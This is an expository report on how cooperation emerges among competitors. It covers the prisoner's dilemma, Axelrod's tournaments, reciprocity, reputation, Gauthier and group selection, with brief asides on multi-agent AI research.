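# How cooperation emerges among competing agents: contest-based and exchange-based accounts

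## The question and the games used to study it

Competitors often cooperate, and biologists, economists, political scientists and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to explain why. For example, two villages might fish the same lake, each wanting the best fishing grounds for itself. They can fight over the grounds. They can also trade, perhaps exchanging fish for timber, or agree not to fish during the spawning season. Or they can join forces to keep out a third village that has begun to send boats.

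There are two explanations for why the villagers might end up helping one another. The first is rivalry between villages. A village whose members fight together will take the fishing grounds from a village where everyone looks after his own nets, so after enough fights the surviving villages are the ones where people help each other. If two villages are evenly matched, losses such as burnt boats may drive them to a truce. The second explanation is that both sides benefit from exchange. The fishermen need timber and the woodcutters need fish, and they would trade just as readily if they had never faced an enemy.

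In this report, the *contest account* is the family of theories in which rivalry, between groups or individuals, produces cooperation. The *exchange account* is the family in which cooperation arises because self-interested parties each gain from dealing with one another. These labels are a convenient way to group theories from several disciplines, and the theorists mostly do not use them.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, made nearly the same distinction between two ways of making a living: production and exchange, and predation and conflict. Exchange increases total wealth, while conflict only redistributes what the struggle doesn't destroy. Hirshleifer was classifying activities, though, whereas the two accounts explain cooperation. In a contest-based account, conflict also gives people a reason to cooperate. He also argued that exchange always takes place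 under the threat of conflict, which makes the two accounts hard to tell apart in practice. Two villages may trade peacefully because trade is profitable or because each has worked out what it would lose in a war, and an observer who sees only the trade cannot tell which.

### Cooperation, coordination and collusion

Cooperation means helping others at some loss or risk to oneself, or not harming them when doing so would benefit oneself. Researchers stress different parts of this definition. The biologist Martin Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, stresses what the cooperator gives up, describing selfish replicators that forgo some of their reproductive potential to help one another. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, focus on the result, which is that agents find ways to improve their joint welfare.

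The cost has to stay in the definition, because help that involves no cost or risk hardly needs a theory. But the cost only has to exist when the agent acts, so a profitable bargain can still be cooperation. For example, a fisherman who hands over his catch for a promise of timber next month takes a risk, even if the timber arrives and he comes out ahead.

Coordination is a different problem. Drivers all want to keep to the same side of the road and hardly care which. Once they know the convention, nobody is tempted to break it. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls such cases, in which all agents share one goal, "mere coordination" and a particularly easy setting. Even so, drivers who follow different conventions will collide. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) accordingly distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail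 to work together, from conflict, where they fail to because their goals differ.

Hammond and colleagues list collusion, which is cooperation among competitors at the expense of third parties, as a further kind of failure. Here the problem is that the agents succeed in cooperating. Two firms that fix a high price are cooperating, because each gives up the customers it could win by undercutting the other, but their customers pay more as a result. Whether cooperation among AI agents is good therefore depends on how it affects others too.

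### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation not to cooperate. In the usual story, police hold two suspects in separate cells and a prosecutor offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only secure token sentences on a lesser charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

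Points can stand in for the sentences, with more points for a better outcome. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row does better by defecting, whatever Column does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does not need to guess what Column will do or know what Column wants. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

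In this game, defection *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives a player more whatever the other does. Mutual defection is the only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only their own move.

The order of the payoffs matters more than the particular numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). Some theorists add that R must be at least the average of T and S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With these payoffs, taking turns would give each player an average of 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from steady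 cooperation.

A second story in the same entry bears directly on the exchange account. Bill has a blue cap, Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's color. Each must decide whether to hand over the cap or keep it, without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. They end up with 3 each if they swap and 1 each if both keep their caps. If Rose gives and Bill keeps, Bill has both caps, worth 4, and Rose has nothing. The payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma, so each does better by keeping their cap, whatever the other does.

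So mutual gain alone does not explain an exchange. Bill and Rose would both profit from the swap, but if they meet only once, choose separately and have no one to enforce the deal, each has a self-interested reason not to go through with it. An exchange theory has to explain why they trade anyway, and the most common explanation is that they will meet again. Researchers studied repeated play from the start. Early in 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row, and the players did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash replied that this was not evidence about what is rational in a single round.

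The game also changes if players can refuse to deal. Suppose each player has a third move, walking away, and both get 2 whenever either uses it. Defection is then no longer the best reply to every move, because against a defector, walking away yields 2 and defecting yields only 1. Players who expect each other to defect will now walk away. Each gets more than the 1 from mutual defection, but less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

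The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example of a *social dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. The lake is another example. Each crew gains by taking a few more fish, but if every crew does so, the stock collapses. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives a case from the AI industry. Automated crawlers, competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites, sent so many requests that some of the sites went down. No one intended this, and the crawlers could no longer download data from those sites.

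### What different contests leave to cooperate about

In a *zero-sum game*, such as chess, one side's gain is always matched by an equal loss to the others. If there are two players, no outcome is better for both than another, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, since the two players' payoffs add up to 6, 5 or 2 depending on what they do. The problem is how to get from a total of 2 to a total of 6.

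Most real fights are not zero-sum either, because fighting uses up lives and resources. In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod described how soldiers in opposing trenches of the First World War practised "live and let live", holding their fire although senior officers tried to stop them. An army could gain ground only at the other's expense, but a quiet day spared lives on both sides, which gave the soldiers a reason to cooperate. The case fits the contest account, since the soldiers had a truce to gain only because they were at war. It also fits the exchange account, since Axelrod explained the truce by reciprocity, with each side making its restraint depend on the other's.

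With three players, cooperation is possible even when the total is fixed. Suppose three players divide 100 points by majority vote. This is equivalent to a zero-sum game, since subtracting a third of 100 from every share makes the payoffs add up to zero. Any two players can agree to take 50 each and leave the third with nothing. The third player can then offer one of the allies 60 and keep 40, and both of them gain by the switch. No division is safe from this, because someone always holds a positive share and the other two can vote to take it. An ally who turns down the 60 and keeps to the bargain gives up a gain that would have harmed the other ally, which is cooperation by the definition above.

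Dafoe and colleagues argue that a third player will typically give at least one pair a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. The exception is a set of separate duels in which no player can interfere in the others' duels. They conclude that pure conflict is almost entirely confined to two-player games, and rare even there. If games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, there are 144 games for two players with two moves each, and the vast majority contain some common interest.

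In team games such as Capture the Flag or Dota 2, the two sides have opposed interests, but Dafoe and colleagues note that members of the same side have entirely common interests. If every member receives only the team's result, no one can gain by letting the others down, so teammates only have to learn to coordinate, which may still be very hard.

A villager on a raid, by contrast, will fish the new grounds if his side wins, whether or not he fought, but he alone would suffer any wound he received. The villagers share an interest in beating their rival, but they face a social dilemma over who fights. Contest theories based on group competition, in which members share their group's win or loss, are mostly about people in his position. An AI team whose members lose nothing individually by contributing is therefore a poor test of these theories, however well it plays.

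Knowing that developers trained an AI system "on competitive tasks" therefore tells us little about whether it had to cooperate. The task may have been a duel with nothing to cooperate about, a many-sided game that rewards making and breaking alliances, a team game that requires coordination, or a team game that also requires personal sacrifice and so calls for cooperation in the strict sense. For a long time, most of these tasks were duels. Dafoe and colleagues compared citation patterns across fields and found that papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning directed around 10–15% of their citations of multi-agent work to research on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. One reason is that two-player zero-sum games have solutions that a computer can find efficiently and that guarantee a player a minimum result against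 any opponent. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* suggests another reason, that a contest with a clear winner and loser is more exciting to watch.

### How the agents learn

The AI agents in these studies are mostly of two sorts, game-playing learners and language models.

A game-playing agent usually learns by *reinforcement learning*. It begins with more or less random moves. After each move or each game it receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that moves that led to higher reward become more likely. The agent becomes skilled over many games. The procedure itself doesn't account for other players' interests, so if the agent comes to help others, it is because helping raised its own reward or because the designers included the others' welfare in the reward. When several agents learn at once, each agent's surroundings keep changing because they include the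 other agents, and a move that once earned a high reward may fail after the others adapt to it.

*Self-play* is training in which an agent improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself, which gives it an opponent of about the right strength at every stage. In the simplest form, the agent always plays its latest version, and may become good at beating its recent self while losing to strategies it dropped long ago. Piche and colleagues guard against this by storing past versions and drawing some opponents from them at random. In a social dilemma, unlike in chess, the copy is a potential partner as well as an adversary, so an agent that learns to defect soon faces a partner that has learned the same.

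A language model has already been trained extensively before it enters a game. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. From this it picks up knowledge, habits of expression, and a great deal about how people bargain and quarrel. *Post-training* then shapes its conduct and skills, for instance through examples of good answers and reinforcement learning on answers that people or automatic checks have scored. Piche and colleagues remark that language models therefore arrive with human-like social norms, unlike the small networks of earlier experiments, which started untrained.

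A language model may cooperate for reasons that have little to do with the game's payoffs. It may be following polite behaviour it learned in post-training, or it may recognise the game. The prisoner's dilemma is widely documented, and a Google Scholar search for the name in 2025 returned about 62,000 results. Piche and colleagues therefore removed the name from their instructions and relabelled the two moves A and B. This makes recall less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the payoffs still have the familiar order and a model may recognise the game from that alone.

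## Cooperation as exchange between self-interested parties

Bill and Rose would both gain by swapping caps, yet each does better by keeping their own. The philosopher David Hume described a similar problem in 1740, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Two neighbours grow corn. One field is ripe today, the other will be ripe tomorrow, and each farmer could use the other's help with the harvest. But the farmer who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow, when his own corn is already harvested. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him. The next day the first farmer doesn't help either, and both lose their harvests.

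Hume's farmers have no particular kindness for each other and know it, though they bear each other no ill will. Hume noted that barter works well enough when both goods are at hand. Trading labour, or ten bushels from a future crop, is harder because one party has to go first and trust the other.

Hume thought it hopeless to try to make people less selfish, but believed they could learn to serve their own interests better by indirect means. A farmer will help a neighbour he doesn't care for if he expects the neighbour to return the help in order to keep exchanging favours "with me or with others". Promises make this exchange more secure, because anyone who breaks one faces "the penalty of never being trusted again". In Hume's account, people come to feel only later that keeping a promise is a moral duty.

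The phrase "with me or with others" covers two mechanisms that later theorists separated. In *direct reciprocity*, I help you because of how you have treated me, while in *indirect reciprocity* I help you because of how you have treated other people. In the second case, I rely on your reputation instead of our shared past.

Adam Smith, Hume's friend, applied the same reasoning to commerce. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he observed that the butcher, the brewer and the baker supply our dinner because it pays them to, and that trade lets each of them specialise and so produce far more. They can keep cooperating without a common enemy. According to students' notes of his lectures on jurisprudence, Smith also claimed that people who deal often are more honest. A merchant who makes twenty contracts a day would lose more by looking like a cheat than he could gain by cheating on any one of them.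 Smith thought ambassadors were less reliable because nations make treaties with each other only two or three times a century, so a single successful fraud may be worth more than a good reputation.

### How likely another meeting must be

Hume's penalty and the honesty of Smith's merchants both depend on future dealings being worth more than one act of cheating. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) worked out how much they must be worth. Suppose Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance *w* that they will play another. Column uses *permanent retaliation*, which means he cooperates until Row defects and always defects after that.

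If Row always cooperates, she gets R in the first round, R in the second if there is one (which has probability *w*), R in the third (probability *w*²), and so on. Her expected total is

R + *w*R + *w*²R + … = R/(1 − *w*).

If she defects from the start, she gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of

T + *w*P/(1 − *w*).

Cooperation is at least as good for her when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) and rearranging gives

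*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If the chance of another round is 0.9, Row expects 30 points from steady cooperation and 14 from defection. If the chance is 0.25, she expects 4 points from cooperating and about 5.3 from defecting, so she defects. She gains nothing by delaying, since she faces the same comparison every round.

Axelrod's *w* also allows for impatience. A player who cares less about next year's payoff than this year's has a lower *w*, even if the other player is certain to be there. Axelrod gave the US Congress as an example of a rising *w*. Turnover at each two-yearly election fell from about 40 percent in the republic's first forty years to 20 percent or less by the time he wrote. Over the same period, politicians in Washington, once notorious for treachery, developed strong norms of returning favours. The timing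 is consistent with his explanation, but much else changed in Washington too.

The condition is even simpler when cooperation means giving help. Let help cost the giver *c* and bring the receiver a larger benefit *b*. Two players who help each other get *b* − *c* each, and two who do not get nothing. A player who takes help without giving any gets *b*. So T − R equals *c*, T − P equals *b*, and helping pays when

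*w* > *c*/*b*.

Nowak's paper gives five rules for cooperation, one of which covers direct reciprocity. Under that rule, if an afternoon spent mending a neighbour's net loses a fisherman one fish and saves the neighbour four, he should help whenever the chance that they will need each other again is above one in four.

The biologist Robert Trivers had brought this kind of reasoning into evolutionary theory with *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). Biologists could already explain help between relatives, who share genes. Trivers wanted to explain help between unrelated animals, and he had to show that natural selection would work against a cheater that took help and gave none. In one of his examples, a drowning man has a one-half chance of dying if nobody helps him, while a rescue attempt carries a one-in-twenty risk that both he and his rescuer drown. If the two men later find their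 positions reversed and the help is returned, each has exchanged a one-half chance of dying for a chance of about one in ten. In the terms used above, *c* is 1/20 and *b* is 9/20, so the rescuer gains on average if the chance of being rescued in return is greater than one in nine.

Trivers applied the model to fish that clean parasites off other fish, to warning calls in birds, and to human beings. He argued that gratitude, guilt, and anger at cheats help keep human reciprocity going. On this view, a person who feels real warmth towards a friend is still taking part in an exchange, because natural selection favoured the feeling for what it brought in return.

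Stevens and Duque (2016) describe some direct evidence from an experiment by Krams and colleagues with flycatchers, small birds that will attack an owl near a nest. Each of 32 pairs had one pair of neighbours that had helped it against an owl and another that had not. When owls then threatened the neighbours, 30 pairs attacked the owl near those that had helped them, 2 stayed at their own nest, and none went to those that had not helped. Self-protection would not explain why all 30 pairs that attacked chose the neighbours that had helped them, though it might explain why they attacked an owl at all.

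### Axelrod's tournaments

The inequality shows when permanent retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile, but not what to do against a partner whose strategy is unknown. Axelrod proved that if *w* is high enough, no strategy is best against all partners, because one should always defect against someone who always defects but never defect against someone who retaliates permanently.

He therefore invited game theorists to send in computer programs that would play one another. Axelrod received fourteen entries from five disciplines and added a program that moved at random. Each program played every other, and a copy of itself, in games of 200 moves with the payoffs used above. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that never cooperated would score 200 each.

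*Tit for tat*, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect, at least until the last few moves. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs did well mainly because they earned close to 600 points when they played each other.

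Among the nice programs, the one that used permanent retaliation scored lowest. Permanent retaliation works well as a threat in a proof, but in the tournament a single defection by the other player ended any chance of later cooperation. Tit for tat retaliates once for each defection, then cooperates again if the other player does.

A program called JOSS shows how an attempt to do slightly better could fail. It played tit for tat, except that it defected one time in ten after the other side cooperated. Against tit for tat, its first such defection came on the sixth move. Tit for tat retaliated on the seventh, JOSS retaliated on the eighth, and they kept alternating until JOSS's second unprovoked defection, on move 25. From then on, both defected on every move. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, both far below 600.

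Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. This time each move had a small chance of being the last, so no program could plan for the final move. The entrants knew that tit for tat had won before, but only Rapoport submitted it, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen entries were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

The second tournament also showed how much a program's success depends on its opponents. *Tit for two tats*, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament with 532 points. In the second it came twenty-fourth, partly because of the program TESTER, which defected every other move against programs that didn't retaliate. TESTER itself finished only forty-sixth because it scored poorly against programs that did. Axelrod then simulated a long series of further tournaments,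 or generations, in which each program became more or less common according to its score. The one exploiter among the top fifteen grew for about two hundred generations, until the programs it exploited had nearly disappeared. By the thousandth generation it had died out, and tit for tat was the most common program and still growing fastest.

Tit for tat never scores more than its partner in a game, because it never defects more often than the partner does. It won both of Axelrod's tournaments by achieving high joint scores with many different opponents. This approach only helps players who want a high total. Roy Behr re-ranked the programs in the first tournament by how far each finished ahead of its opponents, and Axelrod conceded that players with this aim are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. They are in a zero-sum game, where constant defection is the dominant strategy. The exchange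 account therefore requires parties who care more about their own gains than about who gains more, which is often not true of rivals.

Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton had meanwhile taken the argument into biology, in a joint paper of 1981. The players need no foresight, or even a brain. Bacteria can respond to what their neighbours do, and selection favours responses that bring benefits back. The harder problem is how reciprocity begins where everyone defects. With *w* at 0.9, a population of constant defectors earns 10 points each. A single tit-for-tat player among them loses the first round of every game and earns 9, so it dies out. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each from one another. If *p* is the share of its games that a tit-for-tat player has with its own kind, it outscores the defectors when

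30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10,

that is, when *p* is more than 1/21. A small cluster can get established even if its members spend most of their time among defectors. The reverse does not hold, since a nice strategy that can keep out a lone defector can keep out a group of them as well. This is perhaps the best argument for the exchange account as a theory of origins. Cooperation starts and spreads here with no contest between groups, as long as reciprocators meet each other slightly more often than chance would have it.

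### Mistakes, forgiveness and the folk theorem

People misread each other, and messages get lost. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they begin to take turns retaliating, as JOSS and tit for tat did. A second accident may restore cooperation or lead to constant defection. Over a very long game with occasional errors, the four possible outcomes become equally common, so each player averages 2.25 points a round, well below the 3 points for mutual cooperation. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance of misreading the other player's last move, and tit for tat still won. Errors that rare do limited damage in 200 moves, and they presumably hurt the other retaliating programs too.

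In the early 1990s, Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund found strategies that cope better. *Generous tit for tat* lets some defections pass. A player who defects once against a cooperator gains 2 points. If the other side retaliates while the offender goes back to cooperating, the offender gets 0 in that round instead of 3. Retaliating at least two times in three is therefore enough to cancel the gain, so a player can safely forgive up to a third of defections. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, get 1 point each, and return to cooperation. Against a constant defector, though, this strategy cooperates every other round and gets 0 each time it does.

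Forgiveness helps two players stay in a cooperative pattern, but a more basic difficulty is which pattern they will settle into. The relevant result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists commonly knew it before anyone published it. If players are patient enough and will probably meet again, any feasible division of the gains that gives each player more than they could secure alone can be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player can secure 1 point a round by defecting.

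In one possible arrangement, both players cooperate in odd-numbered rounds, while in even-numbered rounds Row defects and Column cooperates. If either player deviates, both defect from then on. Row averages about 4 points a round and Column about 1.5. With *w* at 0.9, Column still does better by complying. Even in an odd-numbered round, when defecting would bring him the largest immediate gain, complying is worth 15.8 points to him and defecting 14. Some strategies also let one player alone hold the other to an unequal bargain of this kind. Constant defection by both players is an equilibrium too, however often they meet.

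Repeated dealings make cooperation possible but not certain or fair, so an exchange theorist needs more than repetition to predict it. One candidate is Axelrod and Hamilton's clusters, which let a population move from constant defection to reciprocity but not easily back. Clusters explain less about who gets the larger share.

### Reputation in place of repeated meetings

Axelrod left reputation out of his basic model. His players know only how the two of them have dealt with each other so far, and they cannot switch to another partner. Real traders often can, and they hear about strangers before dealing with them.

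Suppose villagers meet in ever-changing pairs, and in each meeting one can give help that costs *c* and is worth *b* to the other. Everyone helps unless they know that the other person refuses to help people. Let *q* be the chance of knowing this. Over time, someone who helps gets *b* for every *c* he pays, a net gain of *b* − *c*. Someone who never helps pays nothing and still gets help from those who haven't heard about him, which is worth (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping pays better when

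*q* > *c*/*b*.

This is the rule for direct reciprocity, except that the chance of being found out replaces the chance of meeting again. It can therefore apply even if the same two villagers never meet twice. Someone who loses a quarter as much by helping as the recipient gains should keep helping if more than one person in four will know about a refusal.

Gossip has to be accurate for this to work, and cheats have every reason to hide what they did, which lowers *q*. Also, if I refuse to help a known cheat, a bystander who sees only the refusal may take me for a cheat too. Villagers who judged each other by refusals alone would then punish the people who enforce the rule. They need to know why someone refused, which takes much more information than remembering a neighbour's last move.

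### Gauthier and agreement in a single meeting

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interested people have reason to cooperate even in a single meeting. He contrasted a *straightforward maximizer*, who does whatever benefits her most at each moment and so defects, with a *constrained maximizer*, who cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate too and defects against the rest. Gauthier assumed that people can judge each other's dispositions imperfectly but better than chance.

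Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and the rest are straightforward maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and get 3 each; otherwise they defect and get 1 each. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for another constrained maximizer with probability *q*, in which case she gets 0 and he gets 5. Compared with the 1 point from mutual defection, she gains *p* − *q*/2 on average and he gains 2*q*, so she does better than he does if *p* is more than 2.5 times *q*. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, *p* has to be more than 6.5 times *q*. So people who can tell honest partners from dishonest ones will do well by being honest, provided enough other people are honest.

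Critics objected that an agent would do best by looking like a constrained maximizer and defecting anyway. Gauthier replied that people are not good enough at pretending. Others, including Derek Parfit, argued that even if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it may still be irrational to act on it. That dispute is unresolved, but Gauthier's argument seems strongest where people can see each other's character, and there it is close to an argument from reputation.

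Gauthier also tried to settle how the gains from cooperation should be divided. He argued that rational bargainers will choose the agreement that minimises the largest relative concession any party makes, which in a symmetrical case means an equal split. They will bargain from what each could have had without making the others worse off. A village that burns its neighbour's boats and then offers to stop is therefore not entitled to use the neighbour's losses to bargain for a better deal. Gauthier thought people forced into such a deal have no reason to keep to it once the force is gone. Hirshleifer held that exchange always takes place under the threat of conflict, and would have expected the village to get the better deal.

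### When the last round is known

If both players know which round is last, both will defect in it, because their choices can't affect any later round. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so in theory a hundred rounds with a known end produce no more cooperation than a single round.

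Axelrod replied that people seldom know when they will deal with each other for the last time. That is true of neighbours and colleagues, but contracts have end dates. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson gave a stronger reply in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). The argument from the last round assumes that each player is certain the other is self-interested and will follow the reasoning to its end. If Row instead thinks there is a small chance that Column simply plays tit for tat, even a selfish Column has reason to play that way. With ninety rounds to go, an early defection would gain him 2 points but reveal that he is selfish, and he would lose 2 points in every later round in which they could have cooperated. Both players may therefore cooperate until near the end. People in experiments commonly do something like this, and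 some programs in Axelrod's first tournament cooperated until the final few moves.

### Large groups

The case of the two farmers does not extend easily to a whole village. Axelrod cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes on three differences when many people share a dilemma: the harm from one defection is spread thinly over everyone, the defector may be anonymous, and anyone who defects to punish him also punishes everybody else.

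Suppose fifty villagers maintain a harbour wall. A day's work costs a villager 1 and produces 3, shared equally, so he gets back only 0.06 from his own work. If everyone works, each gains 2 per season. A villager who shirks while the others work gains 2.94 that season. If the others respond by never working again, he gains nothing from then on, so he will prefer to work as long as the chance of another season is at least about one third. That threshold would be almost the same in a much larger village.

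Reciprocity has great difficulty getting started as groups grow. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed this in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), which models natural selection among people who make their contributions depend on how many others contributed last time. If reciprocators insist that everyone contribute, they need a group made up entirely of reciprocators. When nine people in ten are reciprocators, a reciprocator paired at random has a 90 percent chance of a suitable partner, but in a randomly formed group of fifty, the chance that all forty-nine others are suitable is about half a percent. If reciprocators tolerate some shirking, shirkers benefit from their contributions without contributing themselves.

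One answer is to punish only the shirker, by fining or shunning him. But punishing takes effort, and a villager who works on the wall and leaves the punishing to others does better than one who does both. Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can be stable if people also punish those who fail to punish. Such punishment can sustain cooperation in large groups, but it can sustain almost any other behaviour just as well, which is also the difficulty with the folk theorem.

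Reputation can deter shirking with less burden on those who punish. In *Indirect Reciprocity Can Stabilize Cooperation without the Second-Order Free Rider Problem* (2004), Karthik Panchanathan and Boyd linked collective work to one-to-one help. If a villager shirks on the wall, his neighbours punish him by refusing him private help. Refusing saves them effort, so no one is tempted to leave the punishment to others. This still depends on the village knowing who worked and who did not, which is harder in a larger population.

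### Strangers who will not meet again

Many people cooperate even when none of these mechanisms seems to apply. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported a well-known case in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). Students in groups of four could keep money or put it into a common fund, which benefited the group but left the contributor with less. They played anonymously and never met the same people twice. When they could pay to reduce another member's earnings, many did, mostly to punish those who had contributed little, and contributions rose. The punishers could not profit from the higher contributions because they had already moved to other groups.

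Fehr and the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, among others, call this tendency *strong reciprocity*, meaning a willingness to cooperate, and to punish those who don't, even at a loss that one will never recover. If it exists as they describe it, the exchange account leaves out an important part of human cooperation.

Defenders of the exchange account accept that people behave this way but dispute the explanation. Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 2011 that our ancestors could rarely be sure they would never see someone again, and that mistaking a lasting relationship for a single meeting did more harm than the opposite mistake. The payoffs used above illustrate the difference. Suppose the other player starts by cooperating and then plays tit for tat. Someone who cooperates in a single meeting gets 3 when he could have had 5, and loses 2 points.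 Someone who always defects in a long relationship, with *w* at 0.9, gets 14 on average when he could have had 30, and loses 16. A player should therefore cooperate unless he is at least eight-ninths sure that the meeting is a one-off. Natural selection could have produced generous habits for this reason, and those habits might persist even when an experimenter promises anonymity.

Supporters of strong reciprocity point out that people cooperate more when their reputation is at stake, so people can evidently tell when it is and when it isn't. But a habit of cooperating can weaken when reputation is absent without disappearing, so these laboratory results fit both explanations. Punishment is harder for the exchange account to explain, because the habit has to be strong enough to make people spend money punishing strangers who have already wronged them.

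The supporters must also explain how a trait that harms its bearers more than it benefits them could have survived natural selection. Bowles and Gintis suggest that it survived because groups with more strong reciprocators would have tended to win conflicts with other groups.

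## Cooperation as a product of rivalry

The idea that cooperative groups win wars goes back at least to Charles Darwin. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he imagined two tribes competing for the same country. If one had more "courageous, sympathetic and faithful members", who warned and defended each other, it would defeat the other and spread.

Darwin also saw that the bravest men would die in battle more often and leave fewer children, which should make their tribe less brave with each generation. He turned partly to exchange to explain how such men became common in the first place. People would learn that those who give help usually get it back, and they would care about praise and blame. In Darwin's account, reciprocity and reputation start cooperation within a tribe, and war spreads it as more cooperative tribes displace less cooperative ones.

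The biologist Richard Alexander gave rivalry a larger role in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987). He argued that once people had little to fear from predators, the main danger to a human group was other human groups, and each group had to grow and hold together because its neighbours were doing the same. Alexander also did much to develop the theory of indirect reciprocity, and he thought reputation helped hold these large groups together.

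### Selection within and between groups

Whether victories can make up for the loss of brave men depends on how large each effect is. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Each cooperator leaves 0.9 offspring on average, each defector leaves 1, and offspring are the same type as their parents. The first group's next generation has 72 cooperators and 20 defectors, so its share of cooperators falls from 80% to 78.3%. The second group's has 18 cooperators and 80 defectors, so its share falls from 20% to 18.4%. Across both groups, the share falls from 50% to 47.4%.

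Now suppose the two groups fight, and the winner's offspring fill both territories. If the cooperative group wins, 78.3% of the new population are cooperators. If it loses, 18.4% are. With a chance *q* of winning, the expected share is

78.3*q* + 18.4(1 − *q*),

which equals 50 when *q* is about 0.53. A cooperative group that wins slightly more than half the time therefore makes up for everything its cooperators lose. If it wins two times in three, their expected share rises to 58.3%.

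Biologists separate these two effects with an equation that George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets it out. Let *z* be an individual's trait, in this case 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and let *w* be the individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

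Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term is the average difference between parents and their offspring, which is zero in the example. In a population divided into groups, the covariance splits in two:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + average of Cov(*w*, *z*) inside each group,

where *W* and *Z* are a group's average fitness and average trait. Cov(*W*, *Z*) is selection between groups, and the remainder is selection within them. If the cooperative group wins two fights in three, selection between groups adds 10 percentage points to the cooperators' share and selection within groups takes away 1.7. Without any fighting, both parts are negative, because cooperators lose ground inside each group and the cooperative group has fewer offspring as a whole.

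The example favors the contest account because its groups start out so different. With 55 and 45 cooperators, the more cooperative group would have to win 76% of the time to keep cooperation from declining overall. With 52 and 48, even certain victory would leave cooperators at 49.4%. One victory also fills both territories with the same mixture, so a second war would have no difference between groups to act on. Something has to keep making groups different, such as chance in small groups, while migration makes them more alike. In the 1960s, George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that group selection was an inherently weak force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, mathematical models seemed to confirm that it mattered only in a narrow range of conditions, and most biologists dropped the idea.

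### Kin selection as another description

Many of them preferred *kin selection*, William Hamilton's theory that natural selection favours helping others who carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the loss to the helper, *b* the gain to the recipient, and *r* their relatedness. Relatedness usually comes from shared ancestry, but biologists now define it as any genetic similarity above the average. In the two-group example, the average cooperator lives in a group that is 68% cooperators and the average defector in one that is 32% cooperators. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness within groups. A biologist can therefore explain the spread of cooperation through war without mentioning selection between groups, because the benefits of victory go mostly to other cooperators.

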